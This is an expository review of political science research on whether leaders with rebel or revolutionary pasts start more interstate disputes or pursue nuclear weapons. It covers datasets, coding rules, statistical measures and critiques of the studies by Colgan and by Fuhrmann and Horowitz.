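# Rebel and Revolutionary Leaders: Risk-Taking in War and the Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons

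## Rebel leaders, revolutionary leaders and the claim about risk

Many national leaders since 1945 had earlier tried to bring down a government. Some fought guerrilla wars, some plotted coups, and some organised peaceful resistance to a colonial power. Since about 2010, several political scientists who study war have used data on more than a thousand leaders to test whether such a past helps predict what a leader does in office. They find that leaders with a rebel or revolutionary past start more armed confrontations with other states than other leaders do, and that former rebels are also more likely to try to build nuclear weapons.

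Two studies estimate the size of the effect. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan, 2010) compared governments between 1945 and 2001. It estimated that a typical country without large oil exports starts about 0.16 disputes a year under a revolutionary government, or one every six years, and 0.11 under any other government, or one every nine. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 and estimated that a former rebel was about six times as likely as a comparable leader without that past to be pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year. These are averages. Most former rebels never sought nuclear weapons, and many leaders with no rebel past have started wars.

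The two estimates also concern different groups of people. A former rebel is a leader who, before taking office, took part in activity meant to overthrow a government, whether or not it brought them to power. A revolutionary leader came to power through force or mass uprising, helped to lead it, and then transformed the country's institutions. David Ben-Gurion was a former rebel because he fought for Israeli independence before becoming the country's first prime minister. He never became a revolutionary leader, since he headed an elected government in a new state that had no old regime to remake. Ruhollah Khomeini was a revolutionary leader who came to power in 1979 through a mass uprising against Iran's monarchy. The new government replaced the monarch with a clerical Supreme Leader, segregated the sexes and renamed the country the Islamic Republic of Iran. Like most revolutionary leaders,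 Khomeini was also a former rebel, because he had worked to overthrow the shah. Mao Zedong is the clearest case of both, as he fought a civil war for two decades before taking control of China in 1949 and beginning to remake it.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz report an overlap of only 37 percent between their former rebels and Colgan's revolutionary leaders. Revolutionary leaders are much rarer. Colgan counts 84 revolutionary governments out of 1,076, whereas former rebels account for about 36 percent of the years of rule in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data. So a result about revolutionary leaders does not by itself show anything about former rebels in general.

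### Starting a militarized dispute

Much of this research takes its conflict data from some version of the Correlates of War Project's dataset on militarized disputes. The current version, *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014. In a militarized dispute, one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another state's government, officials, armed forces, property or territory. A dispute may contain one incident or many. The definition formally covers force short of war, but a dispute that grows into a war stays in the data with the top hostility score of five.

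Militarized interstate disputes vary enormously in severity. *Democratic Peace and Militarized Interstate Disputes in the Transatlantic Community* (Hellmann and Herborth 2001) includes the "cod wars" between Iceland and Britain, which flared up between the 1950s and the 1970s, and the "turbot war" of 1995 between Canada and Spain. Both were fishing disputes between allies. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was far more serious, but a simple count of disputes gives it the same weight as the turbot war.

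This is a problem for a claim about risk. Hellmann and Herborth found evidence that governments in the fishing disputes used force because they believed a real war with an ally was impossible. A leader who starts such a dispute is taking little risk. Colgan partly addressed the problem by counting only disputes in which a state actually used force, and the main results barely changed.

The data also contain errors. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* recommends dropping 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the set, because they fail the project's own criteria. Some contain no identifiable militarized incident, and others are parts of another dispute. These errors need not favour one type of leader over another, but they are a reason to be wary of small differences.

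Deciding who started a dispute is a separate problem. The initiator is usually defined as the first side to threaten or use force. Gibler and Miller (2023), who break disputes down into single events, use the label "Side A" for the state that took the first militarized action. Colgan instead treats the side that wants to change the status quo, which the Correlates of War data label "revisionist", as the initiator. If one country demands an island its neighbour holds, and the neighbour replies by sending a warship, the neighbour has made the first military move, but the country demanding the island is the revisionist. Colgan chose this measure partly because the dataset's creators warn against using Side A to identify the initiator. A rerun with Side A gave much the same results.

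Neither measure captures a decision to keep fighting. Iraq started the Iran-Iraq War in 1980, but Khomeini's government fought on for six years after Iraq offered to settle in 1982. That choice was arguably as great a gamble as an invasion, but a count of disputes started does not include it.

### Pursuing nuclear weapons

Pursuing nuclear weapons means actively trying to build them. A government that only explores the option, or that has the reactors and engineers for a bomb but does not try to build one, does not count. The list used by Fuhrmann and Horowitz has 41 leaders in 16 countries who pursued nuclear weapons at some point between 1945 and 2000, including Franklin Roosevelt, Clement Attlee, Mao, Charles de Gaulle of France and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya. It leaves out Argentina, Egypt, Syria and Taiwan, although each could arguably be included. Former rebels were in power in all four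 at the relevant times, so leaving them out makes the link between rebel experience and nuclear pursuit harder to find.

A state that builds a nuclear weapon gains strong insurance against invasion without depending on an ally. Many states choose cheaper protection, as Japan does by relying on an American promise to defend it. Building a bomb is expensive. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who drove Pakistan's programme in its early stages, declared that Pakistanis would "eat grass" if they had to. Other governments may respond with economic sanctions and diplomatic isolation, especially if the country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to build such weapons. An enemy may also attack before the bomb is ready, as Israel did when its aircraft bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007. A state is especially vulnerable while it is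 building the bomb, because it has alarmed its enemies and cannot yet deter them.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore treat pursuing nuclear weapons as exceptionally dangerous, and argue that people who have already risked their lives in a rebellion should find it less daunting. But pursuit is weaker evidence of a taste for danger than it looks. A frightened leader may want the bomb as insurance, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz give the wish for independence as much weight as the tolerance for risk.

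### Leader-years, controls and two kinds of ratio

Older statistical studies of proliferation generally had one row of data for each country in each year. Fuhrmann and Horowitz use the leader-year, with one row for each leader in each calendar year, and weight each row by the leader's days in office. This separates leaders who governed the same country in the same year. In 1964, for example, Jawaharlal Nehru, Gulzarilal Nanda and Lal Bahadur Shastri each governed India for part of the year, but by Fuhrmann and Horowitz's account only Shastri began a nuclear explosives programme.

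The drawback is that a leader who rules for a long time takes up many rows. Qaddafi's pursuit of the bomb from 1970 to 2000 accounts for 31 leader-years, about a seventh of all leader-years of pursuit in the sample. All 31 may reflect a single decision. Fuhrmann and Horowitz adjust their margins of error for repeated observations of the same person. In one check, they keep only one row per leader and still find a link between a rebel past and pursuit, though a weaker one.

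Former rebels are more likely to lead countries that have just been through a civil war, and those countries may have their own reasons to arm. To compare leaders in similar circumstances, researchers hold constant measured facts about each country, such as its wealth, alliances or level of democracy. These control variables cannot account for anything that nobody has measured. A control can also distort the results when the leader's past helped to cause it. If former rebels provoke their neighbours, and the neighbours' anger becomes a reason to build the bomb, holding that anger constant hides part of the rebels' effect. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore use the number of a country's borders as their main measure of a dangerous neighbourhood, because a leader's past can hardly change it.

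Results usually come out as a ratio, and it matters which ratio. Relative risk divides one probability by another. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, the odds being the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here are some invented figures for 200 leader-years:

| | Started a dispute | Did not | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former rebels | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
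| Other leaders | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 20/80 = 0.25 |

The relative risk is 0.40/0.20, or 2, so former rebels are twice as likely to start a dispute. The odds ratio is 0.67/0.25, or about 2.7, and reading it as "2.7 times as likely" would overstate the difference. The two measures are nearly equal when events are rare. If the counts were 4 and 2 in each hundred, the relative risk would still be 2 and the odds ratio would be 2.04.

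The odds ratio and the relative risk also differ in the real estimates. The main model in Fuhrmann and Horowitz implies an odds ratio of about 8 for a rebel past. For a country with average characteristics, it gives a yearly probability of pursuit of nearly 25 percent under a former rebel and about 4 percent under anyone else, which is a relative risk of 6.42, or an increase of 542 percent. *Rebel With A Bomb* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2015), a summary for general readers, describes this as "five times more likely". But for West Germany in 1974, where the chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had no rebel past, the model already gives a probability of 28 percent. A former rebel in his place would raise it to 76 percent, so the relative risk is only 2.7, although the odds ratio is still about 8. "Six times as likely" therefore holds for one set of circumstances and should not be applied to every country.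 The 25 percent figure is not typical either, because the calculation assumes a leader who has not yet spent any years in office without seeking the bomb. Across the whole sample, pursuit occurs in about 3 percent of leader-years.

### From states to leaders

For decades, scholars of war paid little attention to individual leaders. Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959) divided explanations of conflict into three levels, the individual, the state and the international system, and the great majority of later scholars worked on the last two. In the classic realist account of nuclear weapons, for example, states seek the bomb when they face external threats, and different leaders would make much the same choice in the same position.

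Jacques Hymans argued in 2006 that a leader's conception of national identity affects whether a country goes nuclear, but he based the argument on the histories of four countries. Testing such arguments on a large scale required data on leaders. Archigos, a dataset published in 2009, recorded how and when leaders entered and left office, and researchers could then add biographical information. Colgan's study of revolutionary governments followed in 2010. Fuhrmann and Horowitz describe their study as the first large statistical study of proliferation to use the leader as the unit of analysis. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Horowitz, Stam and Ellis widened the question from rebellion to military service, family and occupation. They argue that who holds office plays a critical role in when countries go to war, within the limits that domestic institutions and the international system set.

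Counting leaders does not show how much of the effect is due to the leader personally. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, argue that a revolution affects other countries both through the new leader's administration and, separately, through the event itself, which upsets established relationships and creates uncertainty at home and abroad. A revolutionary leader could therefore end up in a dispute soon after taking power without being any bolder than the previous ruler.

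Researchers have offered five explanations for the pattern, and all five can be partly true. Some would account for it even if former rebels were no more willing to take risks than other leaders.

- Selection: rebellion is dangerous, so the people who choose it and rise through it already tolerate risk.
- Learning from successful gambles: a leader whose past use of force paid off becomes confident that force will work again, which political scientists call an efficacy belief.
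- Distrust of allies: someone who has fought for independence is slow to leave a country's safety in foreign hands.
- Weak constraints: revolutions sweep away institutions that might restrain a ruler, and some end in a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which no party, army or other institution can check the ruler.
- Hostility from other states: neighbours fear that the revolution will spread, or see a weakened country as an easy target, and draw the new leader into disputes.

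## How researchers decide who was a rebel or a revolutionary

To test these explanations, researchers need lists of rebel and revolutionary leaders, compiled from biographies and histories. Much of the research is based on two such lists. The list of former rebels depends only on what leaders did before taking office, while the list of revolutionary leaders also depends on what they did in power.

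### LEAD and the former rebels

*Introducing the LEAD Data Set* (Ellis, Horowitz and Stam, 2015) presents the Leader Experience and Attribute Descriptions (LEAD) data, which cover the military service, childhood, education, family life and earlier occupations of more than 2,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004. LEAD builds on Archigos, a list of leaders of 188 countries over the same period that Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled in *Introducing Archigos*. Archigos names the person who actually held power in each country.

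LEAD adds three yes-or-no variables about rebellion. According to *(An Abbreviation of) The LEAD Data Set*, part of the manual for the peacesciencer software package, they record whether a leader had belonged to a rebel group, had been part of a rebel group's winning war effort, and had been part of a losing one. *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force* (Carter and Smith 2020), which reuses the data, reports that 26.2 percent of leaders have a rebel past, 4.4 percent a rebel victory and 2.3 percent a rebel defeat. So about three-quarters of former rebels have neither a victory nor a defeat on record, perhaps because a coup or a protest campaign is not a war. The data contain only about 130 winners and fewer than 70 losers, which limits any test of whether leaders learn from success to trust force.

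Fuhrmann and Horowitz took their coding from a dataset also built on Archigos, evidently an early form of LEAD. They define former rebels broadly, including people who did not use violence, hold a senior position or win. They justify this breadth by saying that their theory depends on the act of rebelling and the danger that goes with it.

### Colgan's two tests for a revolutionary government

Before 2010, researchers had no agreed list of revolutions. Stephen Walt's book on revolution and war used ten cases, Theda Skocpol studied fewer than ten "great" revolutions, and another scholar counted 24 during the Cold War alone. A researcher who picks a handful of cases can easily end up with the ones that fit the theory. Colgan therefore had coders apply one set of rules to every government, and *Measuring Revolution* (Colgan 2012) extended the coverage to 2004.

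A government must pass two tests to count as revolutionary. The first is how its leader came to power. A government passes if the leader led an armed attempt against the state as part of rising to national influence, or if mass demonstrations or an uprising decided the change of government. Colgan calls this an irregular transition, but a leader who took office legally can still qualify. Adolf Hitler does because he led a failed coup in the 1920s, although he later became chancellor legally.

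The government must then have made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas:

- how the country chooses its national executive, and how much power the executive has
- how property ownership is organised
- the place of religion in the state
- the ideology that the government officially professes
- the country's name
- the standing that institutions give to women and to ethnic groups
- whether a revolutionary council or committee governs

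Colgan drew these areas from the revolutions in China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Iran and Nicaragua. Coders compare each government with the one before it, so replacing a theocracy with a monarchy counts as much as the reverse. All seven areas concern domestic policy. If an aggressive foreign policy helped a government qualify as revolutionary, the link between revolution and war would be true by definition.

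Governments that foreign powers installed after a major war don't count as revolutionary, because they may not control their own policy. The founding governments of new states, such as Ben-Gurion's in Israel, don't count either. Different coders judged each case at least twice, and Colgan reconciled the results. Borderline cases and cases with missing information are flagged "ambiguous", so researchers can repeat an analysis, first counting all of them as revolutionary and then none. Colgan also made a much stricter list of eleven "unambiguous" leaders, including Mao, Fidel Castro and Qaddafi, whose governments changed at least four areas.

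### Five leaders under both rules

In the table, "published" means the researchers stated the coding in print. "Inferred" means the coding comes from applying their written rule to the leader's career, so it may differ from the data files.

| Leader | Former rebel? | Revolutionary leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Charles de Gaulle | Yes (published) | Borderline in 1944–46, no from 1958 (inferred) |
| Jawaharlal Nehru | Yes (published) | No (inferred) |
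| Park Chung-hee | Yes (published) | Probably not (inferred) |
| Nikita Khrushchev | Uncertain (inferred) | No (published) |
| Ruhollah Khomeini | Yes (inferred) | Yes (published) |

De Gaulle refused to accept France's surrender in 1940 and led the Free French against Germany and the collaborating Vichy government. Fuhrmann and Horowitz count this as rebellion. They acknowledge that de Gaulle, who wore a regular uniform, might look more like an ordinary soldier, but they apply the same rule to him as to people who fought colonial occupations. Leaving out de Gaulle, or all French leaders, does not significantly change their results.

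Colgan's rule gives a less certain answer. De Gaulle governed twice, and Colgan treats a leader who returns after at least a year away as a new case. The government of 1944–46 passes the first test, since de Gaulle had led armed forces against Vichy. It also changed a great deal compared with Vichy, restoring the name and principles of the Republic, giving women the vote, repealing the anti-Jewish laws and nationalising coal mines and large banks. But Allied armies had done much to put it in power, and a coder could argue that it was foreign-installed. The government of 1958 is easier to classify because its main change, a much stronger presidency, falls in only one of the seven areas. Only this second government matters for the nuclear data, because Fuhrmann and Horowitz list de Gaulle as pursuing the bomb in 1958 and 1959.

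Nehru spent years in British prisons for campaigning against colonial rule but never took up arms. Fuhrmann and Horowitz use him as their example of a nonviolent rebel, and report that their results do not change when they count nonviolent leaders as non-rebels. Under Colgan's rule, the mass protests against the British might satisfy the first test, and the constitution of 1950, which made India a republic and abolished untouchability, partly meets the second. Neither point affects his classification under the rule, because Nehru headed the founding government of independent India.

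Fuhrmann and Horowitz code Indian leaders somewhat inconsistently. In their list of leaders who pursued the bomb, Shastri and Nanda are former rebels but Indira Gandhi is not, although the British jailed her in 1942 during the same independence campaign. Because Gandhi pursued the bomb for more than a decade, this probably makes the link between rebel experience and nuclear pursuit look weaker than it is.

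Park was a serving general who took power in South Korea in a coup in May 1961. Fuhrmann and Horowitz count him as a former rebel and quote a memoir in which he describes the "weighty pressure" he felt after risking death to lead the coup. Unlike Nehru, Park came to office through his rebellion. He easily passes Colgan's first test. On the second, the coup brought change in two areas: it replaced parliamentary government with a junta, and the junta ruled through a revolutionary committee, which it soon renamed the Supreme Council for National Reconstruction. A coder could find a third area only by treating the state's takeover of the commercial banks as a change in the structure of property, which is doubtful because the economy remained largely private.

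Khrushchev fought in the Red Army as a young man. Colgan does not count him as a revolutionary leader because, unlike Lenin and Stalin, he held no senior position in the Russian Revolution. The rule for former rebels does not require a senior position, but Khrushchev is still hard to classify because he joined the Red Army when the Bolsheviks already held the capital, so he was arguably defending a government. A coder who treats the revolution and the civil war as one struggle would call him a former rebel. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list of leaders who pursued the bomb does not settle whether he was one, because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons when he took over.

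Khomeini is one of Colgan's eleven unambiguous cases. The 1979 uprising meets the first test, and the changes that followed fall in at least four of the seven areas: the executive, religion, the status of women and the country's name. His earlier work against the shah also meets Fuhrmann and Horowitz's definition.

### How far the two lists differ

Former rebels account for 36 percent of leader-years, while revolutionary governments make up just under 8 percent of governments. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap because one counts years and the other counts governments, and revolutionary leaders tend to last longer. In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, Kim (2016) used Colgan's later data and found 85 revolutionary leaders between 1955 and 2004. They governed for 839 country-years, or 13 percent of the total, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 36 percent.

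In Kim's data, another 17 percent of country-years belong to leaders who came to power irregularly but did not transform their countries. More than half of the country-years that pass Colgan's first test, on how leaders came to power, therefore fail the second, on policy. Kim classes only half of the revolutionary leaders as having gone through a violent revolution.

The overlap of 37 percent is harder to interpret, because Fuhrmann and Horowitz give it in a footnote without saying what it is a percentage of. If every revolutionary leader were also a former rebel, revolutionary leaders would account for about 13/36, or 36 percent, of the former rebels' years in office, so 37 percent is close to the largest overlap possible on that measure. This is consistent with nearly all revolutionary leaders being former rebels, but most former rebels not being revolutionary leaders. The check is rough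 because the studies cover different years and countries. It is hard to believe that the figure instead means only 37 percent of revolutionary leaders had a rebel past, because Colgan's first test requires an armed attempt or an uprising. The overlap is probably low more because the rebel category is broader than the revolutionary one than because the studies disagree about individual leaders.

### What each definition risks

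A broad definition groups guerrilla commanders, coup plotters and jailed protest leaders together. If only armed struggle changes how people behave in office, including the other leaders will make its effect look smaller than it is. Fuhrmann and Horowitz thought it might be useful to separate terrorism from armed rebellion, but did not have the data.

A broad definition can also give a lot of weight to one historical event. Of the 41 leaders Fuhrmann and Horowitz list as having pursued nuclear weapons, 29 were former rebels. Seven governed France in the 1950s. Another seven are Josip Broz Tito and six of the politicians who took turns heading Yugoslavia after his death. Most of these fourteen count as former rebels because they took part in resistance to occupation in the Second World War. The leaders within each group inherited much the same country and the same nuclear programme, so the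 fourteen are not independent pieces of evidence.

Narrow definitions leave few cases, and how researchers choose them can affect the result. Colgan selected the eleven unambiguous leaders partly by how often major scholars had called their takeovers revolutions. Some of those scholars, like Walt, were studying war. If they best remembered the revolutions that led to wars, the list would be biased towards the finding that revolutionary leaders are warlike.

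Researchers can check for a rebel past as soon as a leader takes power, but they must wait to see whether the government changes three areas of policy before classing it as revolutionary. A finding that revolutionary governments start more disputes is therefore less useful for predicting what a new leader will do. It may partly mean that governments which act radically at home also act radically abroad. War may also cause a government to be classed as revolutionary, for example if it nationalises industry to supply the army.

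Leaders also need time to transform a country, so one who falls from power after six months will rarely have changed property, religion and the constitution. Kim finds that about 40 percent of revolutionary leaders lost office within five years, compared with about 70 percent of other leaders. Part of this difference may exist only because leaders who fell quickly could not qualify as revolutionary.

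### Scores that combine many traits

Some researchers combine a rebel past with other facts about a leader's life in a single index. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis 2015) starts with such an index because many experiences shape a person at once. The book's fourth chapter, *The Experiences That Matter I*, then examines traits such as rebel status, age and education separately.

Carter and Smith built a more formal score with a method from educational testing. An examiner cannot see a student's ability directly and has to infer it from answers to easy and hard questions. Carter and Smith infer a leader's willingness to use force from biographical traits in the same way. For leader *i* and trait *j*, the model is:

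Pr(Y*ᵢⱼ* = 1) = logit⁻¹[β*ⱼ*(θ*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ*)]

The left side is the probability that the leader has the trait. θ is the leader's hidden willingness to use force. α is the level of θ at which a leader has an even chance of having the trait, and β measures how sharply the trait separates hawkish leaders from dovish ones. The function logit⁻¹ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model fixes Hitler at the hawkish end of the scale and the Dalai Lama at the dovish end.

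The score has four versions. The simplest uses eleven traits concerning military service, rebellion and irregular entry into office. The second adds political orientation and psychological measures. The third uses 36 biographical traits, and the fourth adds the political and psychological measures to those 36. According to peacesciencer's *Leader Willingness to Use Force*, the second performs best in Carter and Smith's tests. But many leaders lack data on the added measures, so their second score uses the same eleven traits as their first. The most complete of these measures, ideology, covers 1,199 of the 2,965 leaders, and the psychological index covers only 42.

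The two versions with 36 traits also use information about the outcome they are meant to predict. Some traits, such as having been a lawyer or an orphan, do not obviously make a leader more or less willing to fight. Carter and Smith decided the direction of fourteen such traits by checking whether leaders who had them started more or fewer disputes. A researcher who then uses the score to predict disputes is partly predicting disputes from data on disputes. The versions with eleven traits avoid this problem, but they count a rebel defeat as a sign of hawkishness, just as they do a rebel victory. The theory of efficacy beliefs suggests that the two should have different effects.

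Carter and Smith conclude from the eleven-trait version that military service distinguishes hawks from doves better than a rebel past does. However, the rows of their table appear to be mislabelled, because α is far higher for a rebel past than for a rebel victory, even though about six times as many leaders have a rebel past. In the 36-trait version, where these values are in the expected order, military service and a rebel past distinguish leaders about equally well. None of the scores can show whether rebellion itself matters, because a career officer who never rebelled can also score highly.

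### Leaders since 2004

Extending the data is slow because someone has to research each new leader's past. *Archigos* now lists leaders up to the end of 2015. *Replication Data for: Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Ellis and Stam) contains an update to LEAD, but its description does not give the update's end date. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) documents a newer list of leaders since 1789, designed for studying how long they stay in office. *Codebook for Revolutions Dataset, V1.1* (Ustyuzhanin, Korotayev and Semichev, 2024) covers the revolutions of the twenty-first century, but it codes events, so a researcher would still have to decide which leaders to attach to them.

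The main estimates stop between 2000 and 2004, so they leave out more recent leaders who had been rebels. These include José Mujica of Uruguay and Gustavo Petro of Colombia, who belonged to guerrilla movements before they were elected president, and Ahmed al-Sharaa, whose forces overthrew Syria's government in December 2024.

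## Revolutionary governments and the start of military disputes, 1945–2001

Colgan compiled the list of revolutionary governments for research on oil and military disputes. Between 1945 and 2001, states that depended on oil exports entered an average of 0.69 militarized disputes a year, against 0.44 for other states. Oil exporters tried to change the status quo in a dispute 94 percent more often than other states, and were on the defending side 30 percent more often. This suggests that one common explanation, that oil attracts attackers, is incomplete.

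Oil alone could not explain Libya's aggression either. Colgan points out that Kuwait has at least as much oil and military hardware as Libya but has behaved far less aggressively. Kuwait is a hereditary monarchy, whereas Qaddafi's Libya had a revolutionary government, and Colgan set out to test whether that difference mattered.

### Four kinds of state

The study covers 1,076 governments in 170 countries, or 6,407 state-years (a state-year is one country in one calendar year). A country counts as a petrostate in any year when its net oil export revenue is at least 10 percent of its gross domestic product. Colgan analyses 31 petrostates over 804 state-years, 125 of them under revolutionary governments.

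The outcome is the number of disputes that began in a given year with the state as the revisionist side. Colgan uses Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events, to estimate the expected number of disputes per year, λ. In simplified form, the model is:

log λ = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(revolution) + b₃(oil × revolution) + controls

"Oil" and "revolution" each equal 1 if the state has the feature and 0 otherwise, so their product equals 1 only when the state has both. Because the left side is a logarithm, each term multiplies the rate of disputes instead of adding to it. If b₃ were zero, a revolution would multiply the rate by the same factor with or without oil. The controls include population, income, number of borders, level of democracy, the Muslim share of the population, region, and the time since the country's last dispute.

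The table gives the estimates for a typical state, with 8.3 million people and an income of $2,110 a head.

| Type of state | Disputes started per year | 95 percent confidence interval | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither oil nor revolution | 0.11 | 0.09–0.13 | 9 years |
| Oil only | 0.09 | 0.06–0.13 | 11 years |
| Revolution only | 0.16 | 0.13–0.21 | 6 years |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.22–0.67 | 2½ years |

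Outside petrostates, a revolutionary government starts 46 percent more disputes than another government would, or one extra dispute every twenty years. In a petrostate, a revolutionary government starts more than four times as many disputes as another government would, or about three extra every ten years. If revolution had the same proportional effect in petrostates as elsewhere, revolutionary petrostates would start only about 0.13 disputes a year.

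The figure of 0.39 is imprecise, although even the bottom of its interval is twice the rate for states with neither feature. It may also be somewhat too high as an estimate of the combined effect of oil and revolution. Colgan calculated the four rates with population, income, democracy, religion and borders set to their averages, but let region vary as it does in the data. Revolutionary petrostates are concentrated in the Middle East, so some of the 0.39 may reflect their location. The regression does adjust for region, and the interaction between oil and revolution remains statistically significant.

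In the model without revolutionary governments, more democratic states started fewer disputes, which is a familiar result. Once Colgan added revolutionary governments, that difference was no longer statistically significant. Autocracies may appear more likely to start disputes partly because some of them have revolutionary governments.

### Why oil would magnify a revolution

Colgan relies mainly on two of the five explanations listed earlier, selection and weak constraints. Successful revolutionaries also know how to organise a population for mass violence, and they often take office with that organisation still in place.

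Oil has two opposite effects on a government's willingness to fight. Oil revenue goes directly to the central government, so a ruler can use it to buy political support and survive an unpopular war. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after an eight-year war with Iran that gained Iraq little, and again after losing the war over Kuwait. Colgan found no evidence that any petrostate leader had ever lost office because of a foreign military adventure. Oil revenue also buys weapons, and petrostates spend a larger share of their income on their armed forces than other states do.

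But an oil exporter also has a lot to lose from a conflict. Fighting can interrupt sales, and an opponent can freeze the exporter's foreign assets, as the United States did to Iran during the embassy hostage crisis. Customers may also switch to other fuels permanently, as when Western countries largely stopped using oil to generate electricity after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela repeatedly threatened to cut off oil to the United States but never did, probably because his government needed the money.

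In Colgan's theory, oil makes it easier for leaders to act on ambitions they already have. A leader who wants to overturn the regional order has more use for the freedom and weapons that oil money brings. For a cautious leader, the fear of losing trade can outweigh that freedom, so oil alone need not lead to more disputes.

The more peaceful petrostates may have other reasons to avoid conflict. Hagerdal (2021) describes the conservative oil monarchies as staunch American allies with limited military capabilities. A ruler who relies on American protection has less need to start a conflict, and may also want to avoid upsetting the United States. Kuwait and Libya therefore differed in more than their rulers' willingness to take risks.

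Colgan also considered whether oil causes revolutions. Among developing countries, revolutionary leaders were in power in 15.8 percent of state-years in petrostates and 15.6 percent in other states, so there is little sign that oil makes revolutions more likely. A similar test for metals and other minerals found no effect like that of oil, but only seven state-years combined a revolutionary government with large mineral revenues, too few for a firm conclusion.

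### Does the result survive other tests?

The main model compares countries with one another as well as with their own past. Colgan also ran a fixed-effects version, which compares each country only with itself, for instance Iran under the shah with Iran under Khomeini. This removes the influence of a country's permanent features, such as its location. Revolution was still associated with more disputes, and combining it with oil still had a strong additional effect. The slightly lower rate for petrostates without a revolution was no longer statistically significant, so 0.09 and 0.11 are best read as equal.

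Fixed effects cannot account for things that change at the same time as the government. The Iranian revolution brought Khomeini to power, but also ended Iran's alliance with the United States and threw its army into disorder. Qaddafi took power in 1969, a few years before the price of oil soared. Colgan tried adjusting for calendar year, which deals with shocks that affect all countries alike, but higher oil prices affect exporters and importers differently. Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, argues that claims linking oil exporters to conflict implicitly depend on the price of oil. A measure that only records whether a country is a petrostate misses most of the variation in that price.

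Colgan next removed the important countries, including Iran and Iraq, from the data one at a time, and the results did not change materially. The same was true when Colgan left out rich countries, used a different measure of oil dependence, or stopped counting governments as revolutionary after 24 years in power.

Narrowing the definition of revolution to the eleven unambiguous cases made the effect larger. These cases may over-represent warlike governments, but they include the governments of Mathieu Kérékou in Benin and Ne Win in Burma, neither of which is known for foreign wars.

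Colgan found that leaders who took power by force or through an uprising, but did not transform their countries, did not behave like revolutionary leaders. A willingness to take risks may therefore not be enough to explain the pattern, because coup leaders also risk death or prison. The finding suggests that the wish to remake the existing order, or the destruction of institutions that comes with remaking it, also matters.

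Whether a dispute starts also depends on the opposing state. Two states in conflict can usually find some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Colgan argues that a revolution shrinks the range of such settlements, because the new government demands more. Its opponents cannot tell how much more, or how much risk the new leader will accept, so they may offer too little to avoid a clash.

To account for both sides, Colgan reran the analysis on pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. Revolutionary governments again started more disputes, especially if they had oil. They were also more often the defenders, but Colgan found no evidence that revisionist states singled them out as targets. He attributes this mismatch to disputes in which neither side was labelled revisionist. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the conflict around revolutionary states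 comes from the hostility of other states.

### Russia in the 1990s

Colgan names Russia under Boris Yeltsin as an important exception. Russia was a petrostate that had just been through a revolution, so the theory predicts an aggressive foreign policy. It fought a war within its own borders, in Chechnya, and took part in several disputes with other states during the 1990s. But on the whole Colgan judges it no more aggressive than the Soviet Union had been in the preceding years.

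Colgan gives two reasons. First, Russia's revolution spread power more widely and did not favour a warlike leader. Second, it overthrew a government that was already an adversary of the West. Many revolutionary governments, including Iran's, are hostile to the United States partly because they see the rulers they replaced as too friendly towards it. Yeltsin's government was reacting against a Communist regime, so opposing the old order meant avoiding confrontation with the West.

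Both reasons are plausible, but Colgan offers them after the fact, and both weaken the general claim. The first limits the claim to revolutions that leave power in few hands, a possibility Colgan later examined with Jessica Weeks. The second is a different theory, because if revolutionary governments tend to reverse their predecessors' foreign policies, whether they become more aggressive depends largely on who ruled before, and not only on the new leader's willingness to take risks. Russia did become more aggressive under Vladimir Putin, but Putin did not come to power through a revolution.

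### One war and a handful of leaders

The effect of combining oil with revolution may depend heavily on one war. Jang and Smith (2021), in *Pax Petrolica*, argue that the Iran–Iraq War alone produced this effect, and that the evidence as a whole links oil more closely to peace than to aggression. According to Colgan's reply, *Oil and War* (2021), Jang and Smith add a variable to the models that marks the 18 country-years associated with the war (Iran and Iraq in each year from 1980 to 1988). The combination of oil and revolution is then no longer statistically significant.

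Colgan's original checks could easily have missed this problem, because removing either Iran or Iraq from the data leaves the other country in, and with it part of the war. Colgan did adjust for the "Tanker Wars", the attacks on Gulf shipping, but these were only one part of the conflict.

Jang and Smith's version is not necessarily the right one. Saddam Hussein, a revolutionary leader with oil money, invaded a neighbour, as Colgan's theory predicts. A variable that absorbs the whole war removes the theory's most important example. But a long war can lead to many further clashes, and counting each of them as a new dispute exaggerates how often leaders chose to take a risk. If the result disappears without this one war, it is too fragile to support a general rule about oil-rich revolutionaries. This criticism applies much less to the smaller effect of revolution without oil, because that effect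 comes from states that were not petrostates.

The evidence on oil comes from few leaders, even with the Iran–Iraq War included. Qaddafi ruled Libya throughout the last three decades of the data and probably accounts for about a quarter of the 125 state-years that combine oil and revolution. If all 18 country-years of the war also qualify, Libya and the war together make up about 40 percent. The result holds when Libya is excluded, but the 125 state-years reflect far fewer than 125 independent decisions.

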